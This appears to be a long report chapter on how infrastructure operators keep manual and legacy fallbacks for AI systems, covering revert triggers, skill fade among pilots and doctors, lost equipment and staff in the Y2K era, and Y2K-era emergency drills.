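Some processes cannot stop safely. An aircraft has to keep flying until it lands, and a patient on a ventilator needs air continuously. Stopping can also move the danger elsewhere, as happened when driverless taxis stalled in San Francisco. The operator has to define a safe state for each process and decide how long the process can stay in it.

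### Deciding when to revert

The Y2K calculation still works when an operator knows in advance that it will lose an AI system. If a supplier gives 180 days' notice before withdrawing a model, and a replacement takes 120 days to install and test, the operator has 60 days to decide what to do.

A fallback for a sudden outage must be in place before the outage begins. When to start it depends on how long the service can wait and how long the fallback takes to get going. If a bank can hold payments for four hours and its reviewers need one hour to get started, it has to call them within three hours of the AI stopping.

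It is much harder to set a trigger for an AI system that keeps running but may be wrong. CISA advises operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's output falls below a required level of performance or safety. Operators can look for evidence in several places:

- Staff can compare the AI's output with a separate sensor, or with what they can see and hear.
- Software can flag results that fall outside their normal range.
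- Engineers can check whether the incoming data has become unlike the data used to train the AI, perhaps because the plant has new equipment.
- The supplier can warn its customers that the AI may give bad advice or take the wrong action.

An unusual result may mean that the AI is wrong or that conditions have changed. If the AI suddenly blocks five times as many payments, it may have developed a fault, or criminals may have launched a wave of fraud. Someone has to check a sample of its decisions to find out.

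Suppose five of the bank's reviewers check a total of 200 randomly chosen decisions each day, and the AI normally gets 2 percent wrong. They will find four errors a day on average. If the bank sets its trigger at ten errors in a day, chance alone will set it off about three times a year. If the AI's error rate rises to 8 percent, the reviewers have about a 96 percent chance of reaching the trigger on the first day. If the rate only doubles to 4 percent, they have a 28 percent chance each day and will take three to four days on average to reach it.

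The bank could catch smaller problems sooner by lowering the trigger to seven or eight errors, but it would have more false alarms, and each day of unnecessary reversion would create a backlog. Checking more payments would help but take more staff time. The bank could also respond in stages. After finding ten errors, staff would check a larger sample the same day, and the bank would revert fully only if that sample confirmed the problem. GAO similarly suggested that Day One plans include thresholds for starting and ending a response.

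A threshold for ending the response is just as useful with AI, because managers facing a growing backlog will want to switch the system back on quickly. The bank could require the AI to work alongside the reviewers for several days at its normal error rate before it makes decisions alone again.

The daily check also gives reviewers a reason to keep doing the work by hand. If all 105 took turns, each would get one day of practice every three weeks.

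## How operators lose the skills a fallback needs

Whether one day of practice every three weeks is enough depends on how quickly people lose a skill they have stopped using. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained how operators in industrial plants lose their skills. Engineers automate the routine adjustments and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. But operators learned the process and stayed good at controlling it by making those adjustments every day. When they have to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so they need more skill than on an ordinary day and have had less practice.

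Bainbridge cites studies of process operators moving a plant to a new output level. Experienced operators did it smoothly with a few small changes, while inexperienced ones overshot the target in one direction and then the other. An operator who has only watched the controls for years may perform like a beginner, and may be unable to tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from their own corrections. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs manual intervention, may require the most spending on training.

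An experienced operator can lose a skill, a new recruit may never acquire it, and either may misjudge when to take over. Bainbridge wrote about the kind of plant a utility runs, but she argued her case without measuring the loss. Most measurements come from aviation, medicine and education.

### Skills that fade

Airline pilots spend much of each flight supervising automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots fly a simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand. When they flew the arrival manually, they missed 15 percent of their assigned speeds by more than 10 knots, compared with 8 percent on autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance.

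The pilots did much worse at the thinking that goes with manual flying. When they had to navigate by radio beacon instead of using the flight computer, only one of the 16 got through the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum altitude on the chart. All 16 had trained with radio beacons, but none still practised using them.

Casner and colleagues had no earlier test of the same pilots, so they could not say how much skill each one had lost. But they describe a 1971 experiment that tested pilots before and after four months without flying. Those pilots kept most of their hand-eye skills, while their memory for procedures and other cognitive skills deteriorated significantly.

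Manual skills can fade too. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, were less accurate than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. The two studies' results may differ because Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as being 300 feet off the assigned altitude, whereas *Flying the Needles* measured how far pilots strayed from the ideal path. Bainbridge had expected the finer points of timing and control to suffer most. A water company's operator might remember how to open a valve by hand but need several attempts to get the pressure right.

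Operators may not notice that their skills have declined. Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. They believed they were still highly skilled, but their flying fell below the US airline licensing standard on all five. A manager who asks staff whether they could still run the plant by hand may get an overconfident answer.

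The best-known evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and software can mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterwards, when they used AI only on some days, they found adenomas in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined on days without it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

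Other researchers doubted that lost skill was the cause. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also questioned whether people with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the doctors' detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly.

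A less prominent result from the Polish study also supports the critics. On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, no better than before they had AI. Something that affected days both with and without AI, such as the heavier workload, could explain at least part of the decline.

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before, 26.7 percent during and 27.2 percent after. However, the AI had not improved their results while they had it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose skill.

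Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had given it up, so the effect may disappear after the AI is withdrawn. If so, an infrastructure operator's staff would recover their skills during a long outage, but they would be at their worst in the first few days.

### Skills that new staff never acquire

Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have the same skills. Organisations preparing for Y2K could rehire retired programmers who knew the old systems, but a company that has used AI since it opened will have no former staff who did the work without it.

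Several recent experiments have tested how AI affects learning, but they studied students, programmers and online volunteers, not control-room staff. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn a new programming library with or without AI. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), those with AI did not finish the work significantly faster, and they scored 17 percent lower on a later test taken without it.

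*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller effect after a session of about 15 minutes. The better controlled of its two experiments with fractions analysed results from 585 people. Some had an AI assistant for 11 problems and then lost it without warning. This group solved 71 percent of the last three problems, compared with 77 percent for people who had never had the assistant. Those who had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65 percent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent. People chose how to use the assistant, so other differences between them may account for some of that gap.

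AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. The gains lasted for students who used AI as a tutor but faded for those who let it write the essay.

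These results are compatible if skill depends on how much of the reasoning people still do themselves. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, supports that view. Participants' improvement depended more on how much they kept reasoning independently than on how often they asked for help. Experience may also matter. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones.

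*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that short experiments of this kind do not establish a lasting loss of skill. But they do suggest that a recruit can spend years working alongside a capable AI system without learning the job it does. A utility could test for this by giving new staff some of the work without the AI and checking the results.

### Knowing when to take over

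An operator who can still run the process by hand also has to recognise when to do so. Casner and colleagues tested this by giving the pilots faulty instruments and switching off the warnings that would normally alert them. Nearly every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but many did not work out what it was in time. When one altimeter lagged, 12 of the 16 followed it until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude, although other altimeters in the cockpit were correct. When all the airspeed readings were false, 15 pilots slowed down until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off at least four times.

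Pilots whose minds had wandered more during the session set off the stall warning more often. With only 16 pilots, this does not show that inattention caused the errors, but it fits Bainbridge's account of monitoring. She noted that even highly motivated people cannot stay attentive to a screen where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them write down the readings does not reliably solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

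Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a tank starts to leak and the controller opens the inlet valve a little further each hour. The water level stays normal until the valve is fully open, then starts to drop. By the time the operator takes over, the valve can't open any further to offset the leak.

The operator also needs time to understand what is happening. According to Bainbridge, people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. If a contingency plan allows five minutes for reversion, its writers should not assume that an operator who has been doing other work will know the state of the plant. AIN's *Pilots Speak Out on Automation in EASA Survey* (2013) reports that 72 percent of pilots in a European survey agreed that it was difficult to regain control when automation reached its limits. This is only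 the pilots' opinion, but it suggests that operators need to practice the handover itself.

The decision is harder still when the AI is usually better than the person checking it. Bainbridge argued that an operator in this position cannot verify each of the system's decisions and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Setting triggers and daily samples in advance is therefore especially useful, because it reduces the need to make this judgement under pressure.

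### Setting a practice interval

A retention curve estimates how much of a skill remains after a period without practice. A simple version is:

retention = e^(−t/18)

Here t is the number of months since the last practice, and e is about 2.718. The constant 18 is illustrative and does not come from any study. With this curve, a person keeps 80 percent of the skill after about four months and 51 percent after a year. To find how often staff should practise, choose the lowest acceptable level and rearrange the formula:

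practice interval = −18 × ln(lowest acceptable retention)

For 80 percent, this gives −18 × ln(0.8) = 4.0 months. A larger constant means that the skill fades more slowly. The constants in this table are all illustrative:

| Type of skill | Constant, in months | Interval to stay above 90% | Interval to stay above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing an unusual fault | 9 | 0.9 months | 2.0 months |
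| Following a familiar procedure | 18 | 1.9 months | 4.0 months |
| Working a control by hand | 60 | 6.3 months | 13.4 months |

Hand skills probably last longer because people repeat them until they no longer have to think about them. In an interview with Inside Science, Casner compared them to tying shoes or riding a bike, whereas a cognitive skill requires a person to stop and think. Diagnosis also combines many pieces of knowledge, and missing one can make the result wrong. An operator with a 95 percent chance of remembering each step of a ten-step procedure has about a 60 percent chance (0.95^10) of remembering all ten.

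US aviation rules reflect a similar difference. Casner and colleagues note that pilots can still fly alone in good visibility after almost two years without flying, but lose the right to fly on instruments after six months.

The percentage must refer to something an operator can measure. In the invented bank from the previous section, a trained reviewer clears 40 flagged payments a day. Suppose the bank dropped its daily check and held one practice session for everyone every four months. If the AI failed just before a session, each reviewer would clear 80 percent of 40, or 32 payments a day. The 75 reviewers on duty would handle 2,400 a day, below the bank's minimum acceptable level of 3,000.

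If the bank spread the sessions over the four months, some reviewers would always have practised recently. Average retention would be about 90 percent, and the same 75 people would clear nearly 2,700 payments. That is still too few, so the bank would need either 84 reviewers on duty or more frequent practice. Practising one day every three weeks, as in the original plan, would keep retention above 96 percent on this curve.

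An operator can estimate its own constant by testing staff before a refresher course. If they score 75 percent of their original mark after six months, the constant is −6 ÷ ln(0.75), or about 21 months. Testing at several intervals would show whether the curve fits. The calculation also assumes that one session fully restores the skill, so staff should take another test after the course.

*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024) compared eight pilots who were still flying with eight who had stopped 6 to 12 months earlier and eight who had stopped 12 to 24 months earlier. Gathering information, combining it and estimating seemed more likely to suffer than planning or communication. Pilots also tended to forget how the automated systems worked. Time away from flying did not fully explain the differences, though the results are tentative because the groups were so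 small. An operator should therefore treat the calculated interval as a starting point and shorten it if test scores fall.

### What might keep the skills alive

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that deskilling had no established solution. The proposed remedies are plausible, but most of the evidence for them is indirect.

The simplest remedy is to schedule work without AI. Bainbridge suggested giving operators hands-on control for a short period in every shift. Some operators may welcome this. Bainbridge knew of a plant where they switched to manual control at night unless a manager was present. But in the Polish study, doctors did nearly half their colonoscopies without AI after its introduction, and their detection rate still fell. If they did lose skill, regular unaided work was not enough to prevent it. Staff may also need to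 learn promptly what they missed, for example by comparing their decisions with the AI's at the end of the shift.

A simulator lets people practise failures that are rare in a working plant or would be dangerous there. Bainbridge thought that a very basic simulator could teach how a process behaves, but that people needed a realistic one to learn fast reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that its designers have not thought of, so she recommended teaching general strategies for solving problems. Casner and colleagues found some support for this. Pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better with the faulty instruments in the study, perhaps because the training covered only a few familiar failures.

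A rule on minimum manual hours is easy to check, but it has to define manual work carefully. Eleven of Casner's 16 pilots at least sometimes practised with the autopilot off but left on the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to steer. Only two ever turned off both. Casner and colleagues thought following the display probably did not keep pilots' instrument-reading skills sharp. An electricity dispatcher who enters commands by hand but follows an AI system's every decision would have the same problem.

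Employers can also discourage the practice that maintains manual skills. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* reports that many airlines do not encourage, or even prohibit, manual flying on normal flights, and that pilots worry about small deviations showing up in their flight data. A utility that wants its staff to practise should expect them to be slower for a while and not count that against them.

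*Flying the Needles* recommends that pilots move more often between long-haul and short-haul flying. A water company could similarly rotate staff between a highly automated treatment works and an older one. This would work only while the company still had an older site, and only if the two sites were similar enough for the skills to carry over.

The learning experiments suggest another option, which is to have people reach their own decision before they see the AI's. California's grid operator could ask its reviewers to assess a few outage requests each morning before opening the agents' analysis. This would take much less time than switching the agents off and would show where people and the AI disagreed.

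### Skills that are not worth keeping

Practice takes time from other work, and an organisation can reasonably let some skills go. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, that doctors who spend less effort spotting growths may spend more on examining the whole bowel and deciding what to do next. They called this skill reallocation and compared it with people's use of calculators and autopilots. In their view it becomes unsafe only when an institution fails to preserve the abilities it needs when automation is absent or wrong. They recommended regular practice without AI and separate checks of doctors' performance with and without it.

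Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If that gain is real, and using AI lowers doctors' unaided detection rate by 6 points, a rough calculation suggests that patients would still be better off on average than if their doctors had never used AI, unless the AI was unavailable more than 57 percent of the time. They warn that the trials may overstate the gain, because doctors in the comparison groups may already have lost some skill.

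The average is a poor guide for infrastructure, though. A small daily gain in efficiency would not make up for a town losing its water for a week because nobody could run the treatment works.

The choice of fallback determines which skills an operator has to keep. If a process can shut down safely and stay down until the AI is back, staff need to know how to restart it but may not need to know how to run it by hand. A bank that falls back on rule-based software can manage with fewer manual reviewers, but it still needs people who can update the rules.

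## How equipment, records and staffing fall away

Staff who still know how to run a service by hand also need working equipment, current records and enough colleagues. An organisation can lose any of these through ordinary decisions, such as letting a support contract lapse or clearing out a storeroom, without anyone deciding to give up the fallback.

Y2K showed how little many organisations knew about their own computer systems. According to GAO, the chair of the President's Council said no federal agency had a complete inventory of its information technology before the Y2K work began. Flood, a technology journalist, described a poll of attendees at a Y2K conference in which nearly a fifth of respondents did not know how many programs they had in COBOL, a business programming language from the 1960s.

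Listing equipment did not always help. In 1998 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, hired a contractor to count all its telecommunications equipment. Auditors then visited 24 sites and looked up 1,771 items in the agency's database but found only 798, or 45 percent, according to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's report *The Internal Revenue Service Needs to Significantly Improve the Inventory* (1999). The rate was 74 percent at the large computing centres and 20 percent at the smallest offices. The auditors had picked the items most likely to have date faults, so the rate for all equipment may have been different. Local managers could buy and move equipment themselves, and it often sat in telephone closets where few people saw it.

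The database also listed equipment that the IRS no longer had. *Inventory flaws cloud IRS' Y2K preparations* (Dat, 1999) reported that reviews of four IRS sites had found many of these records. For a fallback, they are probably more dangerous than missing records, because a manager who reads that there is a spare telephone switch in the basement won't buy another.

### Parts, suppliers and records

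The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) nearly ran out of parts for a system it used every day. Its 20 centres for controlling aircraft between airports relied on IBM mainframes called Host computers, which IBM had installed between 1986 and 1988 and expected to last ten years. According to GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (1998), IBM stopped making a key type of circuit module in the late 1980s and dismantled the factory. IBM held the patents and had not licensed anyone else to make or repair the modules. A worldwide search in 1997 found no stock. The scarcest module was called the CLVM, and FAA officials were no longer certain what the letters stood for. By March 1998 the FAA had six spares of it and expected to use the last one during 1999.

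The FAA could foresee the shortage because it recorded every failure, but parts for a fallback can become unobtainable without anyone noticing, since nobody is ordering them.

The FAA planned to gain time by stripping 26 of the modules from computers at its training and technical support centres. This would have kept air traffic moving but left those computers without parts. Any operator short of parts will be tempted to take them from an idle fallback.

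IBM had also lost knowledge of the machine, and told the FAA that it no longer had the skills or tools to check the processor's microcode, its lowest-level instructions, for date faults. Computerworld's *One more air traffic system tested, 75 to go* reports that the FAA hired two retired IBM programmers, who worked through about 5 million lines of microcode with several agency employees. They concluded that the microcode would fail in 2007, not 2000. IBM refused to endorse their tests, and the FAA replaced the computers anyway. GCN's *FAA inches toward modernization with new Host* (1999) says that the new machines were running in New York, Boston and Los Angeles by that April.

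Written records can also be lost. Archives of IT, which collects the history of British computing, notes that Y2K programmers could face low-level code whose original documentation had been lost. Companies could also lose a program's source code, the version that people write and read. The computer runs a translated copy, so the program can keep working for decades after the source is lost. The source of the most reliable programs may be the most likely to go missing, because nobody opens it if the program never needs changing. Other companies bought their software and never had the source at all. It is hard to say how often companies lost source code, because most of the evidence is programmers' stories.

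The National Academies' *Managing ICT Risk*, part of the study of the US Air Force's Y2K work, found that after staff cuts, units rarely reviewed their continuity plans, and that at some bases nobody could find them. In most cases the backup plan was to go back to pen and paper.

A fallback can also stop working because something around it has changed, as the file transfer at Oak Ridge did. A water company might lengthen its customer numbers from eight digits to ten and find, years later, that its old billing software, though unchanged, rejects every account.

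Licences can expire while software sits unused. Archives of IT describes a warning to Y2K teams against testing a system by simply setting its clock forward, because some programs contained licence dates and might treat the licence as expired, or even delete themselves. Some modern software has to contact its supplier's server to confirm that the customer has paid, so an operator that had cut its outside connections might be unable to start it.

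### Too few people

In October 1998, GAO reported that 13 of 24 large federal agencies were worried about finding or keeping computer staff for Y2K. The Justice Department had trouble hiring COBOL programmers, and the Environmental Protection Agency could not easily find people who knew PL/I, another language from the 1960s. One part of the Department of Agriculture had lost 28 of its 403 computer staff, or 7 percent, in six months.

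The government made it easier for agencies to bring staff back and keep those they had. From March 1998, agencies could rehire retired staff for Y2K work without the usual cut in their salary or military annuity. They could pay whole groups of employees, such as programmers, up to 10 percent extra to stay, or up to 25 percent with approval from the government's personnel office. They could also exclude Y2K posts from early retirement schemes. The Treasury said incentives like these were largely responsible for solving the staff shortage at the IRS.

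The staffing shortage may have been less serious than it sounded. GAO called the evidence largely anecdotal, and agencies blamed staffing for delays to only six critical systems. OMB later said new software tools had partly automated the repairs and removed the concern about a shortage.

Still, those remedies took months to arrange, and an operator that suddenly loses its AI will not have that long. They worked because many of the people who had written the old programs were still alive and willing to return. The permission to rehire retirees expired on 31 March 2000, so an agency that wanted them later would have had to ask for permission again.

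A fallback team can become too small to do its job without any layoffs and without a manager having to approve its closure. Suppose the invented bank started with 105 reviewers, lost 7 percent of those remaining every six months and did not replace them. After two years, about 79 would remain. Working five-day weeks, they could clear fewer than 2,300 payments a day, below the bank's minimum of 3,000.

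### Loran, radio beacons and copper telephone lines

Larger physical fallbacks are harder to lose by accident, but their owners can still close them for reasons that have little to do with their value in an emergency.

Loran-C was a network of powerful ground transmitters that ships and aircraft used to find their position. By the 2000s most of them had switched to GPS, whose satellite signals are weak and easy to jam. Telephone networks, banks and power companies also came to depend on GPS for precise time, which an upgraded Loran could have supplied. In 2006 an expert panel appointed by the US government unanimously recommended upgrading Loran and keeping it as a backup to GPS for 20 years, and in 2008 the Department of Homeland Security announced that it would do so.

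The next administration called the system obsolete and expected to save $190 million over five years by closing it. The Coast Guard stopped transmitting on 8 February 2010, and that April it demolished the 1,350-foot tower at Port Clarence in Alaska. In December 2018 Congress told the Department of Transportation to set up a new land-based backup for GPS timing within two years, if funds were available, but none was in place by the deadline.

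The FAA made a different choice about its VOR beacons, which broadcast radio signals that tell pilots their direction from the beacon. GPS had made many of them unnecessary, and in 2016 the FAA published a plan to cut them from 896 to about 590. It chose which to keep based on what an aircraft would need if GPS failed. Over most of the country, a pilot flying at 5,000 feet above the ground should be able to receive a beacon and reach a suitable airport within 100 nautical miles. This minimum acceptable level gave the FAA a reason to refuse further cuts.

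VOR probably outlasted Loran mainly because the agency that paid for it also needed it. The FAA would have to manage air traffic if GPS failed, and many aircraft still carried VOR receivers. The Coast Guard paid for Loran, but few ships still used it, and the phone companies and banks that might have needed it paid nothing. But keeping the beacons doesn't preserve pilots' skill in using them, as Casner and colleagues found with airline pilots.

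Britain's copper telephone lines come closest to being a fallback that nobody decided to end. A copper line carries electricity from the telephone exchange, which has batteries and often a generator, so a simple corded phone works during a power cut. A fibre line carries no electricity, so a phone plugged into a broadband router stops working when the router loses power. BT, the largest operator, was replacing an ageing network whose parts were getting hard to find, and the loss of phones that worked in a blackout was a side effect.

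The regulator, Ofcom, said that phone companies should offer customers who depend on their landline a way to call the emergency services for at least an hour during a power cut. Storm Arwen, in November 2021, left some homes without electricity for more than a week. BT paused its switch to digital phones in March 2022, admitting that it had underestimated the disruption. In May 2024 it postponed the closure of the old network from the end of 2025 to January 2027, partly to protect people whose personal alarms used the old lines. The delay gave BT time to find these customers, but it still planned to close the network that served as the fallback.

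### Using AI to maintain old software

AI can now do much of the work of understanding old programs and rewriting them in modern languages. If using AI for this is cheap enough, an operator might reasonably question paying specialists to maintain an old system at all.

Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. In May 2026 he used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains that about 64 copies of the model worked at once, and separate copies reviewed each change for mistakes. They translated 535,496 lines in 11 days for about $165,000. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The Rust version soon went into daily use, and Willison (2026), a software developer, found it inside a copy of Claude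 Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and so had an interest in the project's success. But the translation was real, and it suggests the cost of keeping old software up to date has fallen sharply.

Bun was an unusually good candidate, though, because it had complete source code, an expert who had written the first version, and tests that made more than a million checks. The tests were in a third language, so they worked on both the old version and the new one. Gergely concluded in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that a team repeating the exercise would need a motivated engineer who knew the code very well, an extremely thorough set of tests and a willingness to spend heavily, all of which a neglected fallback may lack.

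Even with all those tests, the translation introduced 19 known faults, which Sumner's team fixed. One came from a line that looked almost the same in both languages, but in Rust the finished program skipped a necessary step that the developers' test version still performed. Another lowered the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that some real projects reached. Bun's users download it more than 22 million times a month, so they are likely to find such faults quickly. A fallback has no daily users, so its faults may go unnoticed until an emergency.

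AI could help an operator prepare for this while the old system still runs. Engineers could run thousands of past cases through the old system, record its outputs, and use them to test a translated version. AI could also draft the missing documentation for the remaining experts to correct. Once the old system has broken down and the experts have left, engineers may have nothing to check the translated version against.

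The AI may also be unavailable when the operator needs it most. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a related model, and the company disabled both worldwide (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*). Access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5*). The models were out of use for more than two weeks, longer than the whole Bun translation had taken. Customers could still switch to other companies' models, but an isolated operator with no model on site could not.

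Even if a suitable model were available, 11 days would be a long wait for a fallback. By then, the hypothetical bank would have a backlog of 77,000 payments, even with all its reviewers working.

An operator that does the work in advance still has to make sure its own staff can maintain the result. Sumner had Claude follow the original code closely, partly so that the team would still recognise it. If an AI system restructures a fallback so thoroughly that the operator's staff can't repair it, the operator will need AI to fix the software it was keeping in case the AI failed.

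## What was rehearsed, and what the drills found

Staff, equipment and records can each pass an inspection and still fail when they have to work together. A rehearsal lets an operator find these failures before an emergency. The North American electricity industry held two large rehearsals, in April and September 1999.

### The April drill

NERC, the power industry's reliability council, planned a drill to check whether staff could still report each station's output and the flow of power through the grid after losing some of their telephone and data links. An industry witness described the plan to senators in February 1999. The drill would test backup communications without altering the operation of the power system, according to the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Senate Hearing 106-44* (1999).

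About 200 utilities in the United States and Canada took part in the drill on 9 April. One of them, American Electric Power (AEP), served 3 million customers in seven states. Its staff pretended to have lost part of their telephone, microwave and fibre-optic systems, and used radios, mobile phones and separate leased lines instead. AEP (1999) reported that 35 people made about 80 calls and found no major problems.

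The results from the whole industry were more mixed. Donelan (1999), in *Testing backup communication systems between operators*, passed them on to a mailing list for people who ran internet networks. Twenty-two regional coordinators and 2,000 utility staff had taken part. NERC called the drill a success, and no customer had lost power, but its list of lessons included these faults:

- Some of the emergency telephone numbers were wrong.
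- Some radios did not cover the necessary area, so utilities had to move antennas.
- Staff needed training on the backup systems, some of which were so new that people had barely used them.
- The backup channels became congested, and utilities needed to agree whose messages should go first.
- Some transmissions were noisy, and a small number of backup systems did not work at all.

Severe weather in the Midwest also disrupted some of the drill, which nobody had planned.

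These faults were the most valuable result. Staff could correct a wrong telephone number in a minute in April, but the same error could delay a control room for much longer during a blackout. The utilities also had almost nine months left to move antennas and train staff. If everything had worked, they could not have been sure whether their backups were good or the drill was too easy.

The congestion was probably the hardest fault to find without a drill. A utility testing its radios on its own might have heard every message clearly. The problem appeared when many people switched to the backups at once, as they would in a real emergency. Companies that lose the same AI supplier could have a similar problem if they all turn to the same alternative.

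### The September dress rehearsal

By August, utilities had finished most of their repairs. NERC's *The Electric Utility Industry is Y2k Ready* (1999) reported that more than 99 percent of the critical parts of the electricity supply were ready, and that NERC and its ten regional councils had reviewed contingency plans.

The second drill ran from 10 p.m. on 8 September to 2 a.m. on 9 September. NERC chose the date because some old programs used 9999 as a code to stop running, and people had speculated that computers might shut down on 9/9/99. Utilities reported no such failures. According to NERC figures in Kentucky Living's *Passing The Y2k Test* (1999), 15,000 staff from 400 to 500 utilities took part, at more than 1,000 power plants and substations.

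The work was also harder. American Electric Power called in 200 extra people and ran ten scenarios. In one, according to AEP (1999), the main control room lost its communications, and a backup centre took over its duties and recorded information from power plants by hand. Staff had mainly practised making contact in April, but now they also had to use the information they received.

NERC summed up the night as "No problems reported", but the same Kentucky Living article describes a noisy two-way radio that needed repair at Big Rivers, a Kentucky utility. American Electric Power also found some communications problems and planned to change its procedures before the rollover. Noisy backup transmissions had been on the April list, so one drill and five months of preparation had not eliminated them everywhere.

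### Testing repairs is different from testing fallbacks

The Defense Department's programme was larger still, with 36 operational evaluations, 31 major end-to-end tests and 56 large-scale tests of connected systems, according to GAO. For the operational evaluations, commanders identified a "thin line", the smallest set of computer systems that could complete a mission. GAO's *Defense Computers* (1999) reports that the North American air defence command found it needed 65 systems for one task, warning of an attack. The command then set the clocks on its mission support systems forward to 1 January 2000 and checked whether it could still track threats.

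A test of military supply systems took five days because some transactions needed that long to run from start to finish. Route Fifty's *Defense deems date code logistics test a success* (1999) reports that the test involved 44 major systems and more than 1,000 people at 22 sites.

An operator could use the thin-line method to identify which parts of a service depend on AI. But the department used most of these tests to check that its repaired computers would work after the rollover, so even a perfect result would not have shown whether staff could manage without the computers.

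A second GAO report titled *Defense Computers* (November 1999) looked closely at one evaluation. The US Space Command had tested 29 systems in March without first checking that they had contingency plans, leaving that to the systems' owners. GAO also found that when a system was not ready for a test, commanders could follow its contingency plan, postpone the test, assume that the system would work, or rely on someone else to test it later. Only following the plan would have given them practice with the fallback.

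Another series of exercises, Positive Response Y2K, came closer to testing fallbacks. *1999 is "Year of Testing" Y2K Solutions, Hamre Says* (Garamone, 1999) describes how planners took critical systems away during a simulated war, then assessed whether leaders could still make timely decisions and whether the armed services could carry out their contingency plans. An AI-off drill could follow the same outline, but these were command-post exercises, so they probably revealed more about decisions than about manual work.

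The testing missed at least one serious fault. Just after the rollover, a ground station that processed intelligence satellite data failed, and the department had to use backup procedures until 3 January.

### Hospitals practise for midnight

Hospitals tried several kinds of drill. In one, NCH Healthcare System in Florida simulated 54 failures over four hours on 9 September. Observers in orange vests walked into departments and announced, for example, that the blood sugar meters had stopped working, then wrote down how staff responded. More than 350 people took part, and very few said they did not know what to do, according to *The computer screen is frozen, and the heat's off* (1999).

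NCH did not turn off any equipment, so the drill tested what staff knew and whom they would call. It did not show whether a nurse could work on paper for a whole shift. But two features are worth copying: the planners chose failures that had caused the hospital trouble before, and the observers came from outside management, so managers could stay in their departments and respond.

A week later, hospitals across California held a joint drill. About 425 took part according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hospitals Test Y2K Readiness*, or about 350 according to the article about NCH. Some hospitals treated actors with fake injuries. In one labour ward, staff used stethoscopes as if the fetal monitors had failed. At UCI Medical Center, administrators worked through the scenarios on paper.

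The biggest problem in the drill was a real fault in a new statewide computer system that was supposed to show how many beds each hospital had free. For one region, it displayed line after line of zeros. Officials had the figures on paper. They had discovered the fault shortly before the drill, too late to fix it.

### From reading the plan to running without the system

These exercises belong to different levels, each more realistic and usually more expensive than the one before.

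| Level | What people do | What it can show | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | Compare the plan with current staff lists, equipment and contracts | Missing steps and outdated details | Whether anyone can carry out the plan |
| Tabletop exercise | Talk through an invented failure | Confusion over who decides, and plans that conflict | How fast people work and whether the equipment does |
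| Simulation | Respond to an invented failure on a simulator or backup equipment while the normal system keeps running | Skills, response times and faulty backups | Problems that the designers did not include |
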